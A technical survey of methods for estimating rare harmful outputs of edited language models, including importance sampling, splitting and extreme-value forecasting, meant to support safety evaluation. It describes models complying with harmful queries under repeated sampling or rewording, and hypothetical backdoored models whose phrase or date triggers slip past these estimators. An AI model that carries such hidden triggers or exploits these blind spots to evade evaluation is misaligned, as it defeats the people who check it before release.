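With c = 3, the evaluator needs 4,900 samples instead of 400. Long responses increase the number further because the logarithm of a weight is a sum over tokens. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, and the log-ratio of the two models varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 1 + c² is about e³, or 20, and the evaluator needs about 10,000 samples. If the standard deviation is 0.2, she needs 81 million, far more than with plain sampling. A good proposal model produces harmful responses much more often than the edited model but is otherwise very similar to it.

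### When the proposal model misses a kind of harm

Suppose half of the edited model's harmful responses are in English and half in another language, so each kind has a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal model produces the English kind with probability 0.2 and the other kind with probability 1 in 10 million.

About 80 of the 400 samples will be harmful, all in English, each with a weight of 0.00025. The estimated rate is 5 in 100,000, with a usual 95% interval of about 4 to 6, but the true rate is 10 in 100,000. The sample shows no sign of this error because the harmful responses all have the same weight.

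The estimate is still unbiased. About one run in 25,000 will include a harmful response in the other language, with a weight of 500, and the evaluator will calculate a "probability" of 1.25. Averaged over all runs, these rare, impossibly high estimates make up for the half that the other runs miss.

Unbiasedness therefore limits how often the estimate is far too high, but not how often it is far too low. The estimate is never negative and its average is P, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 × P at most 5% of the time. This means that, with 95% confidence, the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. If the limit for this prompt is 1 in 10,000, she can reject the edit when the estimate is above 1 in 500.

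### How many samples a proposal model needs

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that roughly e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting, with a fairly sharp cut-off on a logarithmic scale. Here KL means KL(target ‖ proposal), where the proposal is the distribution that supplies the samples. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 samples, and 15 nats requires about 3 million.

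For a rare event, the target distribution contains only the edited model's harmful responses, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) restates the result with the KL running from this distribution. With plain sampling, each harmful response is 10,000 times as probable under the target as under the model, so the KL is ln 10,000 and the formula gives 10,000 samples. For the proposal model with constant weights, the KL is ln 5 and the formula gives 5 samples. These sample sizes produce one harmful response on average, and getting the error down to 10% takes about a hundred times as many samples.

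The formula can fail when the proposal model rarely produces one kind of harmful response. In the two-language example, the ratio of probabilities is 2.5 for the English responses and 5 million for those in the other language. The KL is the average of the two logarithms, 8.2 nats, so the formula gives about 3,500 samples. But that many samples would almost never include a harmful response in the other language. Averaging the log-ratios understates a large difference on part of the distribution, just as the mean KL on benign prompts can be low even when the model's responses to a few of them have changed.

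Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem includes a margin for this that depends on the spread of the log-ratios. Beh and colleagues show that, over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the relative error goes to zero if and only if n becomes large compared with the ratio for nearly every harmful response the target gives. Half of the harmful responses here have a ratio of 5 million, so the evaluator would need many times 5 million samples and would do better to sample the edited model directly.

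### Harmful responses from five chat models

Chat models that refuse a harmful request once often comply if someone repeats it enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this on five models trained to refuse such requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Without using any jailbreaks, they gave the models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. For each query they took one greedy response and 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1. A trained judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

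| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more queries than Qwen did.

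The right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 refusals, 63% of queries would show at least one "harmful" response even if the model always refused. The result for Olmo suggests the judge did better than this. If false alarms were equally likely on every query, their rate on Olmo's responses could not have been much above 1 in 50,000.

Angell and colleagues then tried to get the same information with less computation. They sampled from a proposal model that blended the model under test with a less safe version of it. Making the proposal less safe produced more harmful responses but also made the importance weights more variable. To balance the two, they used the cross-entropy method to find the proposal with the lowest KL divergence from the distribution of harmful responses under the tested model. They tuned a single proposal on a tenth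 of the queries and used it for all of them.

Their estimates from 1,000 samples per query generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

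The comparison with plain sampling excludes every query for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response, which is 82% of the queries for Olmo. The agreement therefore covers probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, and even in that range 10,000 samples provide only a rough check. For instance, an observed rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Such an estimate might be correct, or the proposal model might have missed the ways in which Phi-4 would comply.

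Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it rose to 0.19 for one of the rewrites, which meant much the same thing. Plain sampling on the rewrites with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful responses, so those high estimates were real. A very low estimate for one wording therefore gives little assurance that the model will respond safely when another user words the question differently.

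Angell and colleagues also tested whether estimates on some queries predict the risk on others. If a share F of queries have a probability of harm no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, using extreme value theory, and predicted the worst case among the remaining 70% well. If they split the rewrites individually, though, nearly every query in the 70% had a reworded version in the 30%, which would make this test easier than predicting the risk on new subjects.

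### Methods that keep sampling from the tested model

An evaluator without a suitable proposal model can sample from the edited model itself and devote more of her computation to responses that seem to be turning harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method of this kind from molecular simulation.

Weighted Ensemble sampling begins with N empty responses, each with a weight of 1/N. The model extends each response by a few tokens, and the program groups partial responses that seem to have similar chances of ending in harm. From each group, the program draws about the same number of copies at random, choosing responses in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies. It repeats these steps until the responses are complete. The estimate is the total weight of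 the harmful responses.

For example, take 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, of which 98 look ordinary and 2 look suspicious. The ordinary group has a total weight of 0.98, so when it shrinks to 50 responses, each has a weight of 0.0196. The suspicious group has a total weight of 0.02, so when it grows to 50 responses, each has a weight of 0.0004. If 10 of the 50 suspicious responses turn out to be harmful, they add 0.004 to the estimate.

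On average, the copies of a partial response have the same total weight as the original, so the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. The choice of groups can reduce or increase the variance. Liu and colleagues found the judge's score unhelpful early on, when a response contains nothing harmful yet, so they first grouped partial responses by the model's internal activations and switched to the judge's score later.

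Sequential Monte Carlo also extends many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes a version guided by a learned function, called a twist, that scores each partial response by how it is likely to end. With a perfect twist, the partial responses would be distributed exactly like the beginnings of harmful responses. An imperfect twist makes the estimate less precise but needn't bias it, since exact likelihood ratios correct for the imperfection.

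A twist is hard to learn when the event is very rare. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on molecular simulation, reports that a method that learns from its own forward simulations got no training signal on one small molecule because the event was too rare. *Foresight* avoids this problem by simulating backwards from the target. This is exact for reversible physical systems, but a language model generates text only forwards.

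*Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*, an earlier paper from August 2026 by four of the Weighted Ensemble researchers, uses a multilevel method, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a toxicity score that exceeds 5 once in 100,000 stories might exceed 1 in 2% of stories, exceed 3 in 2% of those, and exceed 5 in 2.5% of those. Estimating each of these percentages takes far fewer samples than estimating the 1-in-100,000 probability directly. The method doesn't require a less safe version of the model, but Liu and colleagues still class it with methods that construct or learn a proposal distribution, which Weighted Ensemble sampling doesn't do.

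Their own experiments compare Weighted Ensemble sampling with the 2024 version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' method. One test estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, continued a certain opening with a toxic story. Every run used 14,336 samples, and most methods had 40 runs. The row for plain sampling is calculated from the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000.

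| Method | Mean estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
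| Weighted Ensemble, activations then judge's score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

The standard deviations are more informative than the means, because the reference rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories among a million and is uncertain by more than a quarter. Only the last method had a smaller standard deviation than plain sampling, and matching it with plain sampling would take about 2.2 times as many samples. The others returned zero less often than plain sampling (except with random groups), but occasional very large estimates made them less precise overall. Even the best method's standard deviation was larger than the rate it was estimating, so a single run provides little information about that rate.

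In tests of harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, Weighted Ensemble's advantage over plain sampling depended on how rare harmful responses were. For a disinformation query that yielded harmful responses 2.59% of the time, the Weighted Ensemble estimate averaged 2.23%, compared with 1.79% for importance sampling and 1.18% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Plain sampling with the same budget would have been about as precise as Weighted Ensemble, because 2.59% is not rare. For a query about illegal goods, with a rate of 0.25%, the Weighted Ensemble estimates varied less than half as much as estimates from plain sampling would have, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated the rate as zero.

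Liu and colleagues also show what happens when the definition of harm changes after sampling. They set up each method to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate how often the score reached 3. The reference rate was 28.9 in 100,000. Importance sampling gave 12.1 and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 11.3, while one version of Weighted Ensemble gave 28.5. The first two methods, which use a proposal model, had concentrated on the most toxic stories and missed many of the milder ones. An evaluator risks a similar underestimate when an edit causes a kind of harm she didn't anticipate when choosing the proposal model.

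### Tilted distributions and extrapolation

Physicists often study rare events by sampling from a series of distorted distributions and then correcting for the distortion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

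They multiplied the probability of each text by e^(−λφ), where φ is its readability score and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. A negative λ makes difficult texts more probable. They could not sample from this tilted distribution directly, so they used transition path sampling, which cuts a text, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that makes the texts follow the tilted distribution in the long run. They increased the tilt in steps and combined the samples from all the steps with 200,000 untilted samples to reconstruct the original distribution.

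This method generated about as many tokens as 4 million plain samples would, but it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could reach. The smallest estimates are rough. Doubling the run length changed some of them by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues conclude only that they are likely the right order of magnitude.

They also read the texts they found, and many of the hardest to read repeated one syllable dozens of times. The model gave these texts a fairly high probability even though nothing like them appeared in its training data. An evaluator could use the same method to see what a model's rare outputs look like.

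The method requires completions from the model but not access to its weights, and it needs a score that changes gradually. With a readability score, the program can move towards harder texts step by step, but a verdict that is zero for almost every response provides no such guidance. Dorman and colleagues suggest replacing such a verdict with a smoother measure that correlates with it. For harmful responses, somebody would first have to build and check that measure.

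Logit path extrapolation does not use weights. It mixes the logits of the tested model with those of a less safe version, where α is the tested model's share of the mix, from 0 to 1. The evaluator measures how often the mixed model complies at values of α where compliance is common, then extends the trend to α = 1. For example, if compliance is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the estimate at α = 1 is 0.01%. In tests on Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of the compliance rate was close to linear in α wherever compliance was below about 50%.

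Those tests used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and kept only the prompts that Qwen never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to tell which of these Qwen would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the tests measured only how well each method ranked the prompts, so a method that made every probability ten times too low would have scored as well as one that got them right.

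Extrapolation is biased, and it can also miss a kind of harm. If the less safe version complies only in English, moving towards it raises the rate of harmful responses in English but gives no information about those in another language. The fitted line then predicts only the English part of the tested model's rate.

### Reusing the original model's responses

An evaluator checking an edit may already have thousands of responses from the original model, each with a verdict from the judge. Instead of sampling the edited model, the evaluator could reweight these responses by q/p, the ratio of each response's probability under the edited model to its probability under the original.

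Suppose the edit raises the rate of one kind of harmful response from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, which a forward KL of 0.01 nats allows. A set of 10,000 responses from the original model has only a 1% chance of containing an example. If it contains none, the reweighted estimate of the rate is zero. If it contains one, that response gets a weight of 10,000 and the estimate is 100%. Sampling 300 responses from the edited model would produce at least one example 95% of the time.

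The whole-response KL from the edited model to the original is 0.08 nats here, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula gives a required sample size of about one for the two complete distributions. Reweighting would work well for common behaviours. But for the new harmful responses alone, the KL is 13.8 nats and the formula gives a million samples. Reweighting the original's responses can measure how an edit changed harms that the original already showed fairly often, but it can't reveal responses that the original almost never gave.

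The evaluator can solve this problem by taking half of her responses from each model and giving every response the weight q/(½p + ½q), which is at most 2. Among 10,000 responses, about 50 will be of the new kind, each with a weight just under 2, so the estimate will be close to 1%. In the worst case, she needs about twice as many samples as she would if she sampled only the edited model.

The mixture also makes it easier to compare the two models. She can estimate the original model's rate from the same responses and verdicts by using p in the numerator instead of q. The estimated difference between the rates is the average of (q − p)/(½p + ½q) over all the sampled responses, with harmless ones counted as zero. A response that both models give equally often also contributes zero, so unchanged behaviour adds no noise to the estimate.

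She should choose the model once for each response. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models' probabilities at every token. This keeps the proposal model close to the target but gives a much weaker guarantee. With an equal blend, the ratio at each token is at most 2, so the weight of a 300-token response is only guaranteed to be at most 2³⁰⁰.

The mixture can also include a less safe version, which she should make from the edited model because a less safe version of the original wouldn't include behaviour that the edit added. If the less safe version almost never shows some kind of harm, that harm will turn up only in the edited model's share of the responses, at the ordinary rate. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 and 400 responses come from the edited model, she has a 2% chance of seeing an example. The mixture prevents enormous weights, but doesn't make it easier to find harm that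 she hasn't anticipated.

### Diagnostics and guaranteed bounds

The usual diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights. It equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that with too few samples for the distance between the target and proposal distributions, importance sampling will probably get some quantities badly wrong.

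A high value is much less informative. In the two-language example, the 80 harmful responses all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 80, the maximum, even though the estimate is half the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which optimises a less safe version of a model as the proposal, tracks the effective sample size among harmful responses and among all responses. Neither figure would show that the proposal was concentrated on the kinds of harmful response that are easiest to find, because both use only the responses the proposal generated.

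The average weight over all responses, including harmless ones, should be 1. An average clearly below 1 means that the proposal model misses a large share of the edited model's responses. But the harmful responses it misses in the example would lower the average only from 1 to 0.99995.

A better check is to compute q/r for harmful responses from another source, such as red-teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) or earlier plain sampling of the edited model. In the example, a single harmful response in the other language would have a weight of 500, two million times that of the English ones, and would expose the problem. The evaluator can also repeat the estimate with a quite different proposal model. If the two results disagree by more than their error bars, the lower one has probably missed some harmful responses.

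Some methods give bounds that are certain to hold, but only in one direction. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* treats all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, and searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. The program computes the exact probability of each harmful response it finds, and the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on P, however poor the search. If the judge treats every continuation of a harmful opening as harmful, the program can count all those continuations together. A sum above the permitted limit proves that the edited model fails, but a smaller sum doesn't prove that it passes, because the search may have missed most of the harm.

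To pass an edit, the evaluator needs an upper limit on how often a prompt yields a harmful response. Researchers have developed such a limit for crashes in simulated tests of self-driving vehicles. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that importance sampling on black-box systems can dangerously underestimate the probability of a crash without any diagnostic detecting it. Their method, introduced in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), gives up some accuracy for a guarantee against such underestimates.

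The method first uses any available search to collect examples of crashes and safe runs, then trains a neural network to separate them. The network defines a region of conditions meant to contain all the crashes, along with some safe runs. The method then finds the region's most probable points, called dominating points, and centres its samples on them so that no part of the region goes unsampled. Because the region is larger than the set of crashes, its probability is an upper bound on the crash rate. With a weaker classifier, the bound is still correct but further above the true rate.

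This approach works for driving because a scenario is a list of numbers, such as speeds and distances, with a known distribution, and a crash usually remains a crash if the other car is a little closer. Language-model responses lack this geometry because they are strings of tokens, and changing "can't" to "can" may turn a safe response into a harmful one. The language-model methods described here therefore estimate P without a comparable upper bound. To get one, the evaluator still has to sample the edited model directly, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean responses, as it did with random prompts.

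## Estimating how often an input sets off the changed behaviour

When an edit changes the model's behaviour only on rare inputs, the evaluator needs to know how often users will send one. If the rate is one in a million or less, random testing takes a million or more prompts on average to find a single case, so several groups of researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate with less computation. Their methods work when the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts helps predict its behaviour on the worst ones. All of the methods are likely to miss a phrase that switches the changed behaviour on suddenly, because behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't help predict its effect.

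### Why prompts are harder than responses

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem low probability estimation. Let D(x) be the probability that a user sends prompt x, and let h(x) be 1 if the edited model then behaves in the named way and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate

P = Σ D(x) · h(x)

when P is so small that random sampling is unlikely to produce an example. Wu and Hilton use greedy decoding, so all the chance is in the prompt.

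Importance sampling also works for prompts, with each prompt x weighted by D(x), its probability under the prompt distribution, divided by its probability under the proposal. For responses, the edited model computes the numerator of the weight. For prompts, the evaluator first has to write D down as a formula or a program, because logs of past prompts don't give the probability that someone will send a particular prompt.

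Finding the trigger is also harder than finding rare responses. A less safe version of the model can supply rare responses, but building a generator that often writes the trigger requires knowing roughly what the trigger is. Text is also discrete, so the search can't approach the trigger in small steps, and the model may process a prompt one word away from it like any ordinary prompt.

### Searching over inputs

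Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, each of which imitated a kind of text, such as hexadecimal digits, English or Spanish, but drew each token independently. D(x) is therefore easy to compute, as the product of one probability per position. The behaviour was that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, then chose targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times per estimate, too few to expect even one example of most targets.

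Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the distribution at each position separately:

1. It draws some inputs and computes the gradient of the target token's logit, which approximates how much each possible token at each position would raise that logit.
2. It averages these effects over inputs and makes the helpful tokens more likely at each position. A temperature setting controls how strongly.
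3. It samples from the new distribution, counts the inputs that produce the target, and weights each one by its original probability divided by its new one.

For example, suppose the model produces the target only if three particular tokens appear in set positions, each with probability 1 in 100. The true rate is one in a million. If ITGIS raises each probability to one half, an eighth of its samples produce the target, and each of those samples has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. The average estimate is an eighth of 8 in a million, which equals the true rate.

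Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can account for two tokens that have an effect only in combination, which ITGIS can't do because it treats positions separately. MHIS starts from one input and repeatedly proposes a new token at some position, using gradients to choose promising tokens. As in Dorman and colleagues' transition path sampling, an acceptance rule makes the inputs follow a chosen distribution. Here, that distribution favours inputs with a high target logit while staying close to the original distribution. MHIS then reweights the inputs it visited.

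### Recombining activations

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) doesn't look for an input that produces the target. It studies the vector of activations from which the model's last layer computes the logits, and estimates how often that vector would make the target win:

1. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the final activation vector for each.
2. It rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable.
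3. It finds the shortest vector, in these rescaled coordinates, that would make the target token win, and takes its direction.
4. It splits each recorded vector into a part along this direction and a remainder.
5. It pairs every part with every remainder and computes the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of inputs used for the reference probabilities. The program doesn't have to check each one, because the parts that work with a given remainder form a range.

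Suppose the target wins only if the part along the direction is unusually large and the remainder is unusually favourable, and each of these happens for 1 input in 1,000. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, about 10 have each property, but even if the properties are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that any input has both. QLD combines the part along the direction from each input with the remainder from every input. About 10 × 10 of these 100 million combinations succeed, so QLD estimates a rate of one in a million. This is correct under independence, but too high if the two properties never occur together, since the true rate is then zero. The second step removes correlations between the two parts, but that isn't enough to make them independent.

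### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton found that both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and that importance sampling beat activation methods such as QLD. However, an evaluator could not reproduce the way they scored the estimates. Their main measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero because it had found no input that produced the target output. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting the curve required the true probabilities of other target outputs, which an evaluator trying to estimate an unknown failure rate does not have.

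Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. They also fixed an error in the public code for QLD, which improved QLD's results. QLD then did better than both forms of importance sampling on all three models. Their own method, which uses multilevel splitting, did about as well as QLD or better.

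### Splitting a small probability into stages

The multilevel approach described earlier for toxic stories also works for prompts, given a score that shows how close each one comes to failure. Kahn and Harris introduced this approach, known as multilevel splitting, in 1951. A failure rate of one in a million, for example, is six stages of one in ten:

1. Draw a large set of prompts, score them all, and keep the top tenth.
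2. Copy the survivors until the set is back to its original size, then make small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that takes the score below the cut-off, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the prompts in their original proportions above it.
3. Keep the top tenth of the new set, and repeat until prompts start to fail.

If the sixth cut-off is the point of failure, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

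Plain sampling needs 100 million prompts to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10%. If the prompts at each stage were independent, splitting would need about 5,400 per stage, or 32,400 in all. Finer stages reduce the variance further. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) gives the best relative variance that splitting can achieve with n samples as ln(1/P)/n, which is 13.8/n here, compared with about 1,000,000/n for plain sampling. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the copies become independent only after many small changes, and the program has to run the model to check each change.

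*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used splitting to estimate how often random changes to an input make a neural network fail, for instance by misclassifying an image. The method suits images because a program can change every pixel slightly and check whether the classifier comes closer to a mistake.

For text, the evaluator needs a failure that comes in degrees. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies two such failures, responses that are far too long and responses that repeat themselves. Length increases one token at a time, so the evaluator always has a next level to aim for. The study estimated the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 model runs. It needed only the models' responses, so it could cover GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as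 ten open-weight models.

Eshra and colleagues generated each prompt from a short list of random numbers, so that changing the numbers slightly would give a nearby prompt. A fixed formula turned the numbers into tokens using the vocabulary of a separate model. This also defines D exactly, but as a distribution over the token strings the formula selects, not over what people write. Changing the separate model changes the distribution and therefore the estimate. They say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

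### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the final activations instead of the text, because activations can be changed in small steps. They score each activation vector by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The method first runs the model on 65,536 inputs and fits a probability distribution to the activations. It then takes 2,000 activation vectors through a series of stages, keeping the highest-scoring 40% each time, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 stages. At each stage, it makes 900 small moves to every vector, using the fitted distribution to guide them towards realistic values.

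The table gives average losses over the eight input distributions when overestimates and underestimates cost about the same. Lower is better.

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

Splitting's lead over QLD comes mostly from the rarest targets, where the reference probabilities are uncertain. A target with a probability of one in a billion turned up about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so its reference probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded targets that had turned up fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model, but it stayed ahead if they gave extra weight to the rarer of the remaining targets.

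QLD did clearly better than splitting when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates. Its average loss on the four-layer model was then 857, compared with 4,547 for splitting. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, whereas splitting is closer on average but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low. An overestimate may lead an evaluator to hold back a safe edit, while an underestimate may lead her to release a dangerous one, so QLD is the better choice for a release decision. It is also 300 to 400 times faster. She still can't treat its estimate as an upper limit, because QLD tended to overestimate in these experiments but nobody has proved that it does so for other models.

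Repeating a run doesn't reveal the errors. Five runs of splitting on the same target typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors had a standard deviation across targets of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5 to more than 1,000), depending on the model and the inputs.

Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution. Splitting estimates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the target, which equals the true rate only if the distribution fits well in the tails, where there is almost no data. They tested 12 targets on the hexadecimal inputs with several distributions. The share of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low was 92% with a normal distribution, 8% with their standard choice (a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution), and zero with an even heavier tail. An evaluator who didn't already know the answers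 could not tell which distribution to use. The sampler can also reach activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

### Why a sudden trigger defeats staging

Suppose the edited model gives weapons instructions whenever a prompt contains the phrase "harvest moon ledger", which occurs in one prompt in a million, and otherwise refuses as before. The evaluator starts splitting with 5,400 prompts, and there is a 99.5% chance that none contains the phrase. The first stage keeps the prompts that come closest to getting instructions without the phrase, perhaps because they are about chemistry. The program then changes them a few words at a time.

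A prompt containing "harvest moon" scores no higher than one without it, so the program is no more likely to keep it. The cut-off keeps rising among ordinary prompts, and each new stage divides the estimate by ten. After nine stages the estimate is one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low, and no prompt has failed yet.

Splitting is likely to miss the phrase because the evaluator can reach new prompts only by changing old ones, and no series of small improvements leads to it. The arithmetic is still correct. If she could draw fresh prompts from all those scoring above each cut-off, prompts with the phrase would become ten times as common at every stage, and she would soon see one. If each of the phrase's three words raised the score a little, splitting would probably find it.

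Moving to activation space doesn't solve this. The program fits its distribution to activations from prompts without the phrase. If the phrase pushes activations in a direction rarely seen with ordinary prompts, the program has no data on how often that happens. QLD has the same limit, since it can only recombine parts it has already recorded.

### Estimating without an example

Wu and Hilton expect this kind of difficulty. They want estimators that don't depend on finding an input that makes the model fail, even though methods that search for one did best in their own tests. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An evaluator might be unable to write a convincing prompt from 2032, but the network must contain some mechanism for detecting the date, which she could in principle study.

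Wu and Hilton make a similar point using SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Suppose a model misbehaves when the scrambled version of its prompt starts with 40 zeros. No known method of finding such a prompt is much faster than trying about a trillion prompts. But anyone who sees that the model computes this function can treat the bits as coin flips and estimate the probability as 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, without finding an example.

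Such an estimator would also be useful in training. Adversarial training looks for inputs on which a model fails and trains the model on them, so it can't correct failures that the search misses. A developer could instead train the model to lower the estimated probability of failure, which Wu and Hilton describe as a generalisation of adversarial training. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents early ideas for estimating this probability without running the model on specific inputs.

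These ideas don't yet work for a trained language model. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center aims for an algorithm that estimates a network's average behaviour from a description of its structure, possibly one as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. In general, the center hopes only to match sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 result in which Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues beat sampling, including for some rare events, but on simple networks with random weights instead of trained ones.

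### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, then use the highest values to predict how close the worst prompt in a much larger set would come.

For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the behaviour, which differs between prompts even when none has failed in testing. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p and spreads out the small values. Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

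ln S(ψ) ≈ c − kψ,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and c and k are constants. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 or one in a million would exceed.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent random values follows one of only three families of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. The theory doesn't establish that a given model's scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues support that choice mainly by showing that forecasts based on it work.

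For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁸ and the highest p is about 10⁻⁶. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 6/8. The highest p should therefore be about 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400, among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each topic, then computed the probability that four Claude models would respond with one particular sentence giving a key fact, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tested, starting from as few as 100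 prompts, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

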